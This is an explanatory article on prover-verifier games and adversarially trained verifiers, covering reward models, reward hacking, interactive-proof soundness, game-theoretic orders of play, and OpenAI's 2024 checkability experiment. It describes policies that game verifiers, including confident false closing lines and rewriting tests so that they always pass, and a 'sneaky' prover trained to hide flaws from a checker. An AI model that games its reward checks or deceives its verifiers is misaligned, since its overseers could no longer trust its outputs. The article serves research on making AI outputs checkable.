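# Prover-verifier games and adversarially trained verifiers

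## Learned verifiers, the models trained against them, and what a verifier should guarantee

A prover-verifier game is a method of training AI models. One model, the prover, gives an answer and reasoning meant to show that the answer is right. A second, usually weaker model, the verifier, learns to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The prover also earns reward when the verifier accepts a wrong answer, so training exposes the verifier's mistakes and gives it a chance to correct them. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game. Other groups have since trained models of human preference against an opponent in much the same way, and have done something similar with the tests that grade coding agents.

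Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers train language models. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People are too slow and expensive to score millions of outputs, so a program or another model usually does it. "Verifier" here means any program or model that does the scoring. The practical problem is that a policy trained for long enough against a fixed verifier tends to find outputs that score well without being good.

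### How a score becomes a reward

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and produces several answers, and the verifier gives each answer a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. An answer's correctness affects training only through its score.

For a mathematics problem the verifier can be a short program that compares the final answer with a key. Most requests have no key. For those, developers use a reward model, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build one. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better. A language model with a small extra layer, which outputs a single number, then learns to give the preferred response the higher number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical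 model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the leader's probability to about 88 percent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. It is about 0.13 if the preferred response led by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trailed by 2. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every response changes nothing. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick this response over the alternatives, but it does not guarantee that the response is true.

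### A verifier that is right 99 times in 100

Suppose a verifier marks answers to mathematics questions with a 1 (accept) or a 0 (reject), and is right on 99 of 100 answers of the kind the policy gave before training. Its one error is to accept a wrong answer that ends with a confident claim that the result checks out when substituted back into the equation. Now take a question so hard that all 100 of the policy's answers are wrong. The verifier rejects 99 and accepts the one with the confident claim, so training reinforces only that answer. In the next round the claim appears more often and earns more reward, and after enough rounds nearly every answer includes it. The verifier has not changed, but it is now wrong almost every time. Its 99 percent accuracy applied to the earlier mix of answers, which the policy no longer produces.

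Training goes better on easier questions. If the policy gets 10 of 100 answers right, training reinforces those ten along with the bad one. But the policy has to work out a correct answer afresh for every question, whereas the same closing line works on all of them, so the trick has its biggest advantage on hard questions. A person would also have the most trouble noticing the trick on those questions.

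The score that the verifier gives is the proxy reward, and the quality that the score should measure is the true reward. Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward while the true reward falls or stands still. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference between the two as a "proxy gap",

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y),$$

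where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r^{\star}$ the true reward and $\tilde{r}$ the proxy. Early in training, they argue, a high score usually does go with quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the verifier's own training data, and there the superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Part of the cause is that a single number throws information away: a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, and the fabricated one is often cheaper to produce.

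Hacking is easiest to study where researchers can compute both the proxy reward and the true reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model solves arithmetic puzzles in one program file and can also edit the file that tests the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, so a model can get a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 by rewriting the test so that it always passes. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a simpler setup with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Some questions include a hint at an answer, and on those the proxy reward is given for the hinted answer, while the true reward is given only for the correct one. When the true reward is hard to measure, researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and train smaller proxies against it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning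 from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this method to work by Gao and colleagues in 2023.

The problem is older than language models. The video-game agent in OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* scored 20 percent higher than human players on average through behaviour that its designers never intended. Lambert points out that the problem also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks a reward model improves at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but the reward model measures the wrong thing.

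### Why holding the policy back is only a partial remedy

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a number that measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another; it is zero when the two are identical. Training subtracts a multiple of it from the reward, so that the policy maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

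where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The cost is large when the new policy puts a lot of probability on outputs that the old one hardly ever produced.

The hard question from the example shows how the penalty's effect depends on $\beta$. With the penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The trick answer starts at 1 percent. With $\beta = 1$ it rises only to 2.7 percent, and the verifier is still right about 97 percent of the time. The trick answer reaches 60 percent with $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6 percent with $\beta = 0.1$, where the verifier is right on fewer than one answer in 200.

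A strong penalty therefore protects the policy from the trick. But if the one accepted answer in 100 had been correct, the penalty would have held it down to 2.7 percent too, because it limits how far the policy moves regardless of whether the move is an improvement.

Researchers disagree about how much repairing the verifier itself can help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that a better reward model would solve the problem in principle, but that whether this would work in practice was arguably one of the biggest open questions. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model of preferences. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is closer to Lambert's view, citing a proof that true reward eventually declines under aggressive optimisation of a proxy, though it also gives a theoretical reason why combining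 several reward models helps. None of this rules out a verifier whose mistakes are rare enough, or hard enough to find, that a policy learns to do the task instead of exploiting them.

### Training the verifier against an opponent

Adversarial training is one way to look for such a verifier. The technique comes from work on image classifiers, which can give a wrong label after a tiny, deliberately chosen change to a picture. An attacker searches for inputs that the current model gets wrong. The developer adds those inputs to the training data with their correct labels and retrains the model. The attacker then repeats the search on the retrained model, because fixing one weakness may leave others or create new ones.

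*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the reward function an agent. Its running example was a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Amodei and colleagues observed that such a system is already in an adversarial relationship with its reward function, and that the policy has the advantage because it can keep searching for loopholes while the reward function is a "static object" that cannot respond. A reward agent could respond by looking for situations that the policy's side of the system rated highly but a human would label as bad, and learning from them. It would have to be more powerful than the policy "in a somewhat subtle sense", which the paper does not define. The proposal is one paragraph in a list of ten approaches and came with no experiment.

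In the example of the closing line, an attacker rewarded only for wrong answers that the verifier accepts would probably find the line quickly. Training the verifier on a batch of these answers, labelled as wrong, would then teach it to ignore the line. The labels are reliable because the attacker's successful answers are wrong by construction, whereas nobody knows which high-scoring answers are bad when an ordinary policy's scores go up.

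That construction needs a source of ground truth. An answer key is enough for school mathematics. For open-ended writing, the 2016 proposal relied on human labels. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) objected that collecting labels this way would be expensive and difficult, and noted that Amodei and colleagues never implemented the idea.

### Completeness and soundness

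Attacking and repairing a verifier could go on forever, so it helps to have a standard for when it is good enough. Theoretical computer science has had one since the 1980s. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) studies a conversation between two machines, a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier is honest but has limited time to decide whether a claim is true. The prover should be able to convince the verifier of a true claim but not a false one, and checking should be quick however long the proof took to find.

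Factoring shows how a weak machine can check a strong one. A prover might claim that 8,051 is the product of two smaller numbers. Finding the factors by trying the primes in order takes 23 attempts, ending at 83, but checking the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication. For a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, no published method finds the factors on an ordinary computer in any useful time, but the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second. If the prover makes the same claim about 8,053, which is prime, any pair of smaller numbers it sends will fail this check, however persuasive the accompanying argument is.

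The first half of the example illustrates completeness, which means that some prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. The second half illustrates soundness, which means that no prover can get it to accept a false one. A verifier needs both, since one that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. Factoring takes a single message and allows no error, but the general definition lets the prover and verifier exchange many messages and toss coins, and it allows a small chance of error. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) states this definition with two error rates. The verifier must accept the honest prover's case for a true claim with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_c$, and must reject a false claim with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_s$, whatever the prover does. The two rates must add up to less than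 1, which excludes a verifier that ignores the prover and tosses a coin. Repetition reduces the errors. If a false claim passes each independent round half the time, it passes twenty rounds in a row less than once in a million.

Soundness differs from accuracy because it must hold whatever the prover does. The verifier in the earlier example is 99 percent accurate on ordinary answers but has almost no soundness, because a prover that knows about the closing line can use it every time. Hammond and Adam-Day draw a related contrast for a weak, trusted model that checks code from a strong, untrusted one. Training for low average error yields a verifier that is usually right on new code, though it may still accept some incorrect programs. Training for low worst-case error aims at a verifier that is unlikely to accept even one incorrect program. They would prefer the second for safety-critical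 systems but acknowledge that the first is by far the more common objective in machine learning.

Multiplying claimed factors is a provably sound way to check them, but a neural network comes with no proof that it will reject every wrong answer. Soundness for a learned verifier therefore has to be the weaker guarantee that no prover in some stated class can get a wrong answer accepted. In practice, that class often includes little more than the attackers someone has managed to train.

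### Who moves first

When the prover and verifier both learn, the outcome depends on what each can expect of the other, which is the subject of game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy chosen in anticipation of the other player's best reply, and the other player, the follower, sees that strategy and makes that reply.

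*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small game in which this changes the result. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the row player, who picks Up or Down, and the second is the payoff to the column player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the row player should pick Up, which pays more than Down against either column. The column player can work this out and picks Left, so each gets 1. But if the row player commits to Down beforehand, the column player does better with Right, and the row player gets 2. The commitment has to be binding. Merely announcing Down would change nothing, because the column player knows the row player would gain by switching back to Up. The order also matters, because if the column player commits first, the best choice is Left and each gets 1 again.

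A verifier that insists on proof is in roughly the row player's position. While the prover sends no proofs, insisting on them is a poor policy, because the verifier rejects many correct answers it could have guessed. If the verifier commits to the rule anyway, the prover's best reply is to start sending real proofs wherever they exist, and the verifier ends up better off. This is why a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is attractive. In it, the verifier fixes its rule first, knowing that the prover will then choose its best reply.

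The order in which the prover and verifier move can decide whether useful proofs appear at all, because their interests are only partly opposed. Both benefit when the verifier accepts a right answer, but only the prover benefits when the verifier accepts a wrong one. If their interests were exactly opposed and both could randomise, the order would make no difference, a consequence of von Neumann's minimax theorem that Conitzer discusses. Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders to find the ones that work.

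## The first prover-verifier game, 2021: why the order of moves matters

Anil and colleagues studied a game with yes-or-no questions. Both players see the question, the prover sends the verifier a single message, and the verifier replies with a probability that the answer is yes. Training rewards the verifier for the right answer and the prover for a "yes" from the verifier, even when the correct answer is no.

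Each player has a loss function, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(1 \mid x, z)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the prover's message, $y$ is the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and $p_v$ is the probability the verifier assigns to an answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and messages. The two formulas differ only in that the verifier's contains the correct answer $y$ where the prover's always contains 1.

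Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent. If the answer is yes, both losses are about 0.11, and a more convincing message would lower both. If the answer is no, the prover's loss is still 0.11 but the verifier's is 2.30. The prover therefore helps the verifier with true claims and misleads it about false ones. The verifier also has to be too weak to answer the questions alone, since otherwise it could ignore the prover.

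Anil and colleagues wanted this game to end in completeness and soundness in their strictest form, with no errors of either kind.

### Eight orders of play

A strategy in this game is a rule for handling every possible question, and for a neural network it is a setting of the weights. The prover fixes its strategy, the verifier fixes its strategy, and a question appears together with its correct answer. These three events can happen in six different orders. The players can also choose their strategies simultaneously, either before or after the question appears, which makes eight orders in all.

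For each order of moves, Anil and colleagues asked whether equilibrium is *necessary* and whether it is *sufficient*. It is necessary if every complete and sound pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and sufficient if every equilibrium is complete and sound. If it is necessary but not sufficient, good outcomes are stable but useless ones can be too, so training may settle on a useless one.

| Order of play | Necessary? | Sufficient? | What goes wrong |
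|---|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier together, then question | Yes | No | Coordination failure |
| Question, then prover and verifier together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
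| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its rule after seeing the question. If the question is whether 8,051 is a product of two smaller numbers, the verifier can adopt the rule "always say yes". This rule is right about 8,051, so its loss is zero and training doesn't push the verifier to learn how to check factors, even though the same rule would be wrong about the prime number 8,053.

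Flood-the-zone happens when the prover commits first. Suppose half the numbers are prime, and the prover commits to sending real factors whenever they exist. The verifier then learns to accept claims backed by factors with near certainty and to reject the rest. On the rejected half the prover's loss is enormous, because $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. If the prover instead commits to sending the same meaningless message every time, a verifier that cannot factor numbers can do no better than answer 50 percent, and the prover's loss is only 0.69. The verifier's average probability of "yes" is one half in both cases, but a near-certain rejection raises the prover's loss far more than a near-certain acceptance lowers it, so the prover does best by telling the verifier nothing. The name refers to a disinformation strategy of putting out so much material that people cannot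 tell what is true.

The players can fail to coordinate when they choose their strategies at the same time. For example, the verifier might answer 50 percent to every claim without reading the messages, while the prover sends a random number each time. If only the prover changes, it gains nothing by sending real factors because the verifier ignores them. If only the verifier changes, it gains nothing by reading the messages because they are random numbers. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though both would do better on true claims if they changed together.

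### Why it works when the verifier commits first

In both orders that work, the verifier fixes its strategy before the question appears, and the prover chooses a reply to that strategy. The proof assumes that the verifier has at least one strategy that is perfectly complete and sound, and that the prover can send the proofs this strategy requires.

Necessity is easy to prove. If the verifier uses the perfect strategy and the prover sends a real proof whenever one exists, the verifier's loss is zero, so it cannot do better. The prover cannot do better either, because every true claim already passes and no message can make a false one pass.

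The argument for sufficiency starts with a verifier whose strategy is not complete and sound. Either the verifier never fully accepts some true claim, whatever the prover sends, or some message gives a false claim a chance of acceptance, and the prover's best reply includes that message. In both cases the verifier's loss is above zero, provided that the question has some chance of coming up. If the verifier switches to a complete and sound strategy, its loss drops to zero, because the prover's best reply is to send real proofs of the true claims, and the false claims fail whatever it sends. Since the verifier could have done better by committing to a different strategy, it was not in equilibrium, so every equilibrium must be complete and sound.

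The switch is the step that fails in simultaneous play, because there the verifier cannot count on the prover to respond.

The logarithm causes a small problem here too. If the verifier gives every false claim a probability of exactly zero, the prover's average loss is infinite no matter what it does with the true claims, so a prover that fixes its strategy before the question appears has no incentive to give real proofs. The problem goes away if the prover chooses its reply to each question separately, or if the verifier's probabilities never reach zero.

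The assumption that a perfect verifier exists is a bigger limitation. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, note that many classification problems have no perfectly complete and sound strategy when proof size is limited. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the result also fails if the verifier is allowed some error on false claims. A verifier-leading equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system, even under the looser definition in which the two error rates need only sum to less than 1.

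The verifier's loss is an average, so common questions can outweigh rare ones. For example, a true claim might come up 10 percent of the time, a common false claim 80 percent and a rare false claim 10 percent. The verifier has two imperfect checks, and the prover's message affects neither. Both accept the true claim, but the first catches only the common false claim and the second only the rare one. If the verifier picks a check by coin toss, the true claim always passes and each false claim passes half the time, so the system is valid, with an average loss of 0.62. But the verifier can lower its loss to 0.14 by tossing a coin to choose between using the first check and rejecting everything. It then always rejects the common false claim, but it accepts the true claim and the rare false claim half the time each, so it can no longer tell them apart. The error rates add up to 1, and the system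 is no longer valid. Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is to train on the worst case instead of the average.

*Prover-verifier games improve* (2024) proves a version of the 2021 theorem for language models, with no limit on the provers' model class. The proof does not establish whether real training meets the theorem's premises.

### The binary erasure channel

An equilibrium is useful only if training can reach it. Anil and colleagues examined this in a game small enough to solve by hand, named after the binary erasure channel, which either delivers a bit correctly or erases it. The prover sees a 0 or a 1, each equally likely, and tries to get the verifier to say "1" every time. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send the true bit or a blank, but not the wrong bit, so a message of "1" proves that the bit is 1.

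Let $a$ be the fraction of ones that the prover reports as "1", and $b$ the fraction of zeros that it reports as "0". Everything else is a blank. If the verifier learns quickly, its probability of saying "1" settles at the following values for the three messages:

$$q_1 = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}, \qquad q_0 = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}, \qquad q_{\text{blank}} = \frac{1-a+\lambda(2-a-b)}{(2-a-b)(1+2\lambda)}$$

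The small constant $\lambda$ smooths the probabilities to keep them away from exactly 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the verifier accepts a "1" with probability 95.5 percent and a "0" with probability 4.5 percent. How often it accepts a blank depends on the share of blanks that come from ones. If $a$ and $b$ are both one half, ones and zeros produce equally many blanks, and the verifier accepts a blank with probability 50 percent.

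In simultaneous play, the prover treats the verifier's current probabilities as fixed. When the bit is 1, a "1" has a 95.5 percent chance of acceptance and a blank only 50 percent, so $a$ goes up. When the bit is 0, a blank has a 50 percent chance and a "0" only 4.5 percent, so $b$ goes down. By the time $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, nine in ten blanks come from zeros, and the verifier accepts a blank only 13.6 percent of the time. That gives the prover even more reason to send a "1" when the bit is 1. In the end, the prover proves every true claim, and the verifier treats a blank exactly like a "0".

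Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce a loss, reaches this outcome from any starting point that gives every permitted message a nonzero probability. So training avoids the bad equilibria in this game, even though simultaneous play has them in general.

A prover that moves first also takes the verifier's response into account. Each extra "1" it sends removes a blank that came from a one, so the verifier trusts the remaining blanks less and the prover's false claims succeed less often. At $a = b = 0.5$, raising $a$ changes the prover's loss at a rate of $-0.65$ if the verifier stays fixed. The verifier's response adds $0.91$, for a total of $+0.26$. Sending more proofs therefore increases the prover's loss, and training lowers $a$ instead of raising it. A second theorem shows that the prover again ends up flooding the zone, sending only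 blanks whatever the bit.

The two theorems differ only in whether the prover anticipates the verifier's response. The first theorem assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, even though a fast learner behaves like a follower and the verifier is supposed to lead. Hammond and Adam-Day recommend the opposite, updating the prover faster, to reach a verifier-leading equilibrium. In the erasure channel, a fast verifier does no harm because the prover's updates ignore how the verifier will adapt.

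Training directly for a verifier-leading equilibrium takes a lot of computation, because the exact update for the verifier depends on how the prover would respond to each small change. Hammond and Adam-Day note that this calculation becomes intractable for a large prover. Anil and colleagues therefore trained for a Nash equilibrium. Every verifier-leading equilibrium in their game is also a Nash equilibrium, so this did not rule out the outcomes they wanted. But some Nash equilibria are useless, so they had to check afterwards which kind they had found.

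### Why training accuracy misleads

The verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of whether it has learned to verify. It can get every answer right without checking anything if an irrelevant feature of the prover's messages happens to correlate with the correct answer. Anil and colleagues call such a feature a "tell", as in poker.

Tells are easiest to see when the prover is fully cooperative, with training that rewards it only for right answers. The prover and verifier can settle on a private code in which one token means yes and another means no. Accuracy is then perfect, but a dishonest prover could send the "yes" token every time.

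Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Every picture contains both sea and sky, so neither is evidence of the class. A cooperative prover, Merlin, can still signal the class to the verifier, Arthur, by showing him a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur then classifies every picture correctly. But when an adversarial prover, Morgana, starts showing sky from pictures of boats, Arthur does not know who sent a patch, so he learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to show parts of the actual boat or island.

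Something similar happens in real text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) examined an earlier method in which one network picks a few words from a beer review and a second network predicts the rating from those words alone. The first network tended to pick colour words such as "yellow". It could use some colours to signal a positive rating and others a negative one, even if the colour had nothing to do with the beer's quality.

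Adversarial training makes such codes harder to maintain, but it does not rule out signs in the wording that a claim is false. A half-trained prover may phrase its false claims a little differently from its true ones, and the verifier may learn to detect this difference, which a better prover would remove.

Anil and colleagues therefore test a verifier by freezing it and giving the prover more resources. In one version of the test, they keep training the prover against the frozen verifier. In the other, they take the prover's message about a particular question and adjust it with a powerful general-purpose optimiser to make the verifier as confident in "yes" as possible. These versions match the two orders of play that work, in both of which the verifier commits first. The retrained prover has to choose one strategy for all questions, while the optimised message is a reply to a single question.

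### What the frozen verifiers did

The first experiment used the erasure channel again, with small neural networks and 16 possible tokens. Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for every update of the prover, which helped keep the verifier from ignoring the messages early on. The verifier learned the right rule after about 400 iterations. They then froze it and tested it against a prover trained for another 500 steps and against directly optimised messages. In both tests, it accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted every claim, true or false.

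Anil and colleagues report these results as a "precision" of 1.0 against 0.0, but label the measure "specificity" in the captions of the same tables. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and specificity is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts everything when half the claims are true has a precision of 0.5, so the 0.0 can only be specificity. They kept training until the frozen verifier passed, so the perfect score shows that training can reach a sound protocol in this game, but is little evidence of how reliably a fixed amount of training would do so.

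The second experiment, FindThePlus, is closer to a real task. Each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one 3-by-3 plus sign, which is either red or blue. The prover always argues that the plus is blue. It sees the whole image and sends the verifier a message of 32 numbers. The verifier sees only parts of the image, through four movable windows, and uses the message to decide where to point them.

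Before the game began, Anil and colleagues briefly trained the prover to recognise the colour of the plus, until it was right about 80 percent of the time. Its first messages therefore carried some information, which made the verifier less likely to start ignoring them. Training the prover to convergence beforehand made the results worse. During the game, each network started with one update per round, but the prover's updates increased to as many as 15 per round when the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75 percent. The prover was then learning faster than the verifier, as Hammond and Adam-Day later recommended.

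The players learned a protocol that a person can follow. If the plus is blue, the prover sends its location, and the verifier looks there and accepts. If the plus is red, the prover sends the location of the patch that looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier looks there and rejects.

| Share of false claims rejected in FindThePlus | Trained in the game | Trained with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|
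| Against a retrained prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Against directly optimised messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

Both verifiers still accepted all the true claims. The contrast is about as large as it could be, and since the cooperative verifier also learned to answer correctly with its own prover, the adversarial incentive probably explains it. The 0.99 is a best case, though, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training and Anil and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on the frozen test, from the best of four runs with different random starting points.

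Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems describe exact equilibria, which are hard to reach, and that how the players behave near equilibrium needs more study. They warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. They also note that a verifier might pass the frozen test and still accept a false proof that is hard to find. The optimiser changes a message in small steps, each of which has to make the verifier more confident, so it might not reach a false proof unlike anything the prover sends.

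Their images had 100 pixels, and the method has been hard to extend to larger ones. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, attribute this to playing the game on raw pixels, where training is difficult and the selected pixels mean little to a person. In their version, a separate pretrained model turns the image into a list of recognisable concepts. Merlin and Morgana each select a few of these, and Arthur must use the selection alone to name the class or decline to answer. Turan and colleagues report better results than pixel-based games on complex, high-dimensional images. They measure soundness as how often Arthur avoids a wrong class when Morgana makes the selection, so the result depends on how well Morgana has learned to mislead him. Their theory allows for imperfect players, but its guarantee depends partly on Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's, which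 they say cannot in general be estimated from data.

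## Training language models to be checkable: OpenAI's 2024 experiment

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried the prover-verifier game on language models. The prover wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and both players came from the GPT-4 family. The researchers wanted the verifier to be hard to fool and the prover's solutions to be easy for people to check. They call the second property legibility. The small verifier stood in for a person because it can score far more solutions than people can.

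OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, includes one of the problems. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. Current models solve problems like this easily. The problems come from GSM8K, which *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives as an example of a "saturated" benchmark, where researchers attribute the remaining errors to bad labels. The provers in the 2024 experiment still got many of the problems wrong.

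### Right answers that people struggle to check

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover without a verifier. A program compared the prover's final answer with the answer key, and the prover earned reward only for a match. Accuracy rose a lot. The solutions also grew longer, because the prover solved each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

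People given 45 seconds per solution judged this prover's work less accurately and more slowly than the same model's work before training. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was largest on questions the model could not solve reliably, where checking is most useful.

The reward was correctness, and the answers did become more correct, but a property that the reward did not measure got worse. This is therefore not reward hacking in the usual sense.

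Newer models show signs of a similar pattern. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. They cut each trace off at many points, gave the first part to a much weaker model, and recorded how often it could finish the problem correctly. The more accurate models tended to write traces that helped the weaker model less (the correlation was −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for trace length). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh of the twelve for helpfulness to weaker models. But Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a model can be both accurate and helpful to weaker models. The study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show that training for correctness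 made the traces less helpful. The OpenAI experiment is better evidence on that point because it followed one model through training.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues call their method checkability training. In each round, they train the verifier and then the prover. The two train on separate halves of the problem set, so the verifier scores the prover only on problems that the verifier has not seen.

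The verifier learns from solutions labelled right or wrong using the answer key. In round 0, the base prover writes all of them after seeing a few worked examples. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of previous rounds replace some of the base prover's solutions, with an equal share from each round, while the number of solutions per problem stays the same. Half of the solutions in each of these replacement sets are correct.

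Both models restart from their original weights each round. Only the verifier's training data carries over, so any improvement in the verifier between rounds has to come from that data. The data includes tricks from earlier rounds, so the verifier in round 4 still trains on those from round 0.

The prover is a single model, randomly assigned a helpful or sneaky role for each problem. In the helpful role, it is prompted to write a detailed explanation followed by the answer. In the sneaky role, it is also prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing the flaw out. In both roles, a higher verifier score increases the reward, but the helpful prover must give a correct answer and the sneaky prover an incorrect one. As usual, a small KL penalty keeps the prover close to its starting point.

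In the 2021 game, one prover always argued for "yes", so it was rewarded for deceiving only when the true answer was no. In the 2024 experiment, the sneaky prover can train on every problem, because a mathematics problem has endless wrong answers to argue for.

The verifier's weights are fixed before the prover starts training against them. This only roughly matches the order of play that Anil and colleagues found to work, because the verifier learns from replies to earlier verifiers, whereas a true leader would anticipate the prover's next reply.

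The verifier $V$ gives each solution a score, which can be any number. Its loss compares pairs of solutions to the same problem, using the Bradley-Terry model that developers also use for reward models:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\,\mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\log\sigma\big(s\,[V(x,z_1)-V(x,z_2)]\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,V(x,z)^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two solutions, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The sign $s$ is 1 if only $z_1$ is correct, −1 if only $z_2$ is correct, and 0 if both are correct or both are incorrect. A pair with $s = 0$ adds a constant 0.69 to the loss, so it has no effect on the verifier's training.

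The paper's formula lacks the minus sign in front of the first term. This looks like a misprint, since a verifier that minimised the printed version would learn to score wrong solutions above right ones. The sign appears in the loss that Kirchner and colleagues cite as similar, from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

The second term keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it they could drift, because the first term depends only on the differences between scores. Ouyang and colleagues handled the same problem after training by adding the same constant to every score.

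### The theorem behind the game

Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this game ends where it should. In the ideal version the verifier's score $v$ lies between 0 and 1. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $h(x)$ and $s(x)$ be the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem $x$. The verifier minimises

$$\ell_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, l\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, l\big(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x))\big),$$

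where the loss $l$ is zero if the score equals the correctness and positive otherwise. The prover maximises

$$R_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, r\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, r\big(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x))\big).$$

The second argument of the reward $r$ is 1 when the solution fits the prover's role, meaning a right answer from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover. The theorem places two conditions on $r$. A solution that fits the role must receive a higher reward than one that does not, whatever the verifier's scores. Of two solutions that fit the role, the one with the higher verifier score must receive the higher reward.

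Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each of those solutions a 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a 0 to every wrong solution from any prover in the same family of models. In Theorem 1, this family consists of all deterministic rules for turning problems into solutions. The theorem states that the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

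The proof is similar to the one from 2021. If the pair is complete and sound, the verifier's loss is zero and neither role can increase its reward by changing strategy.

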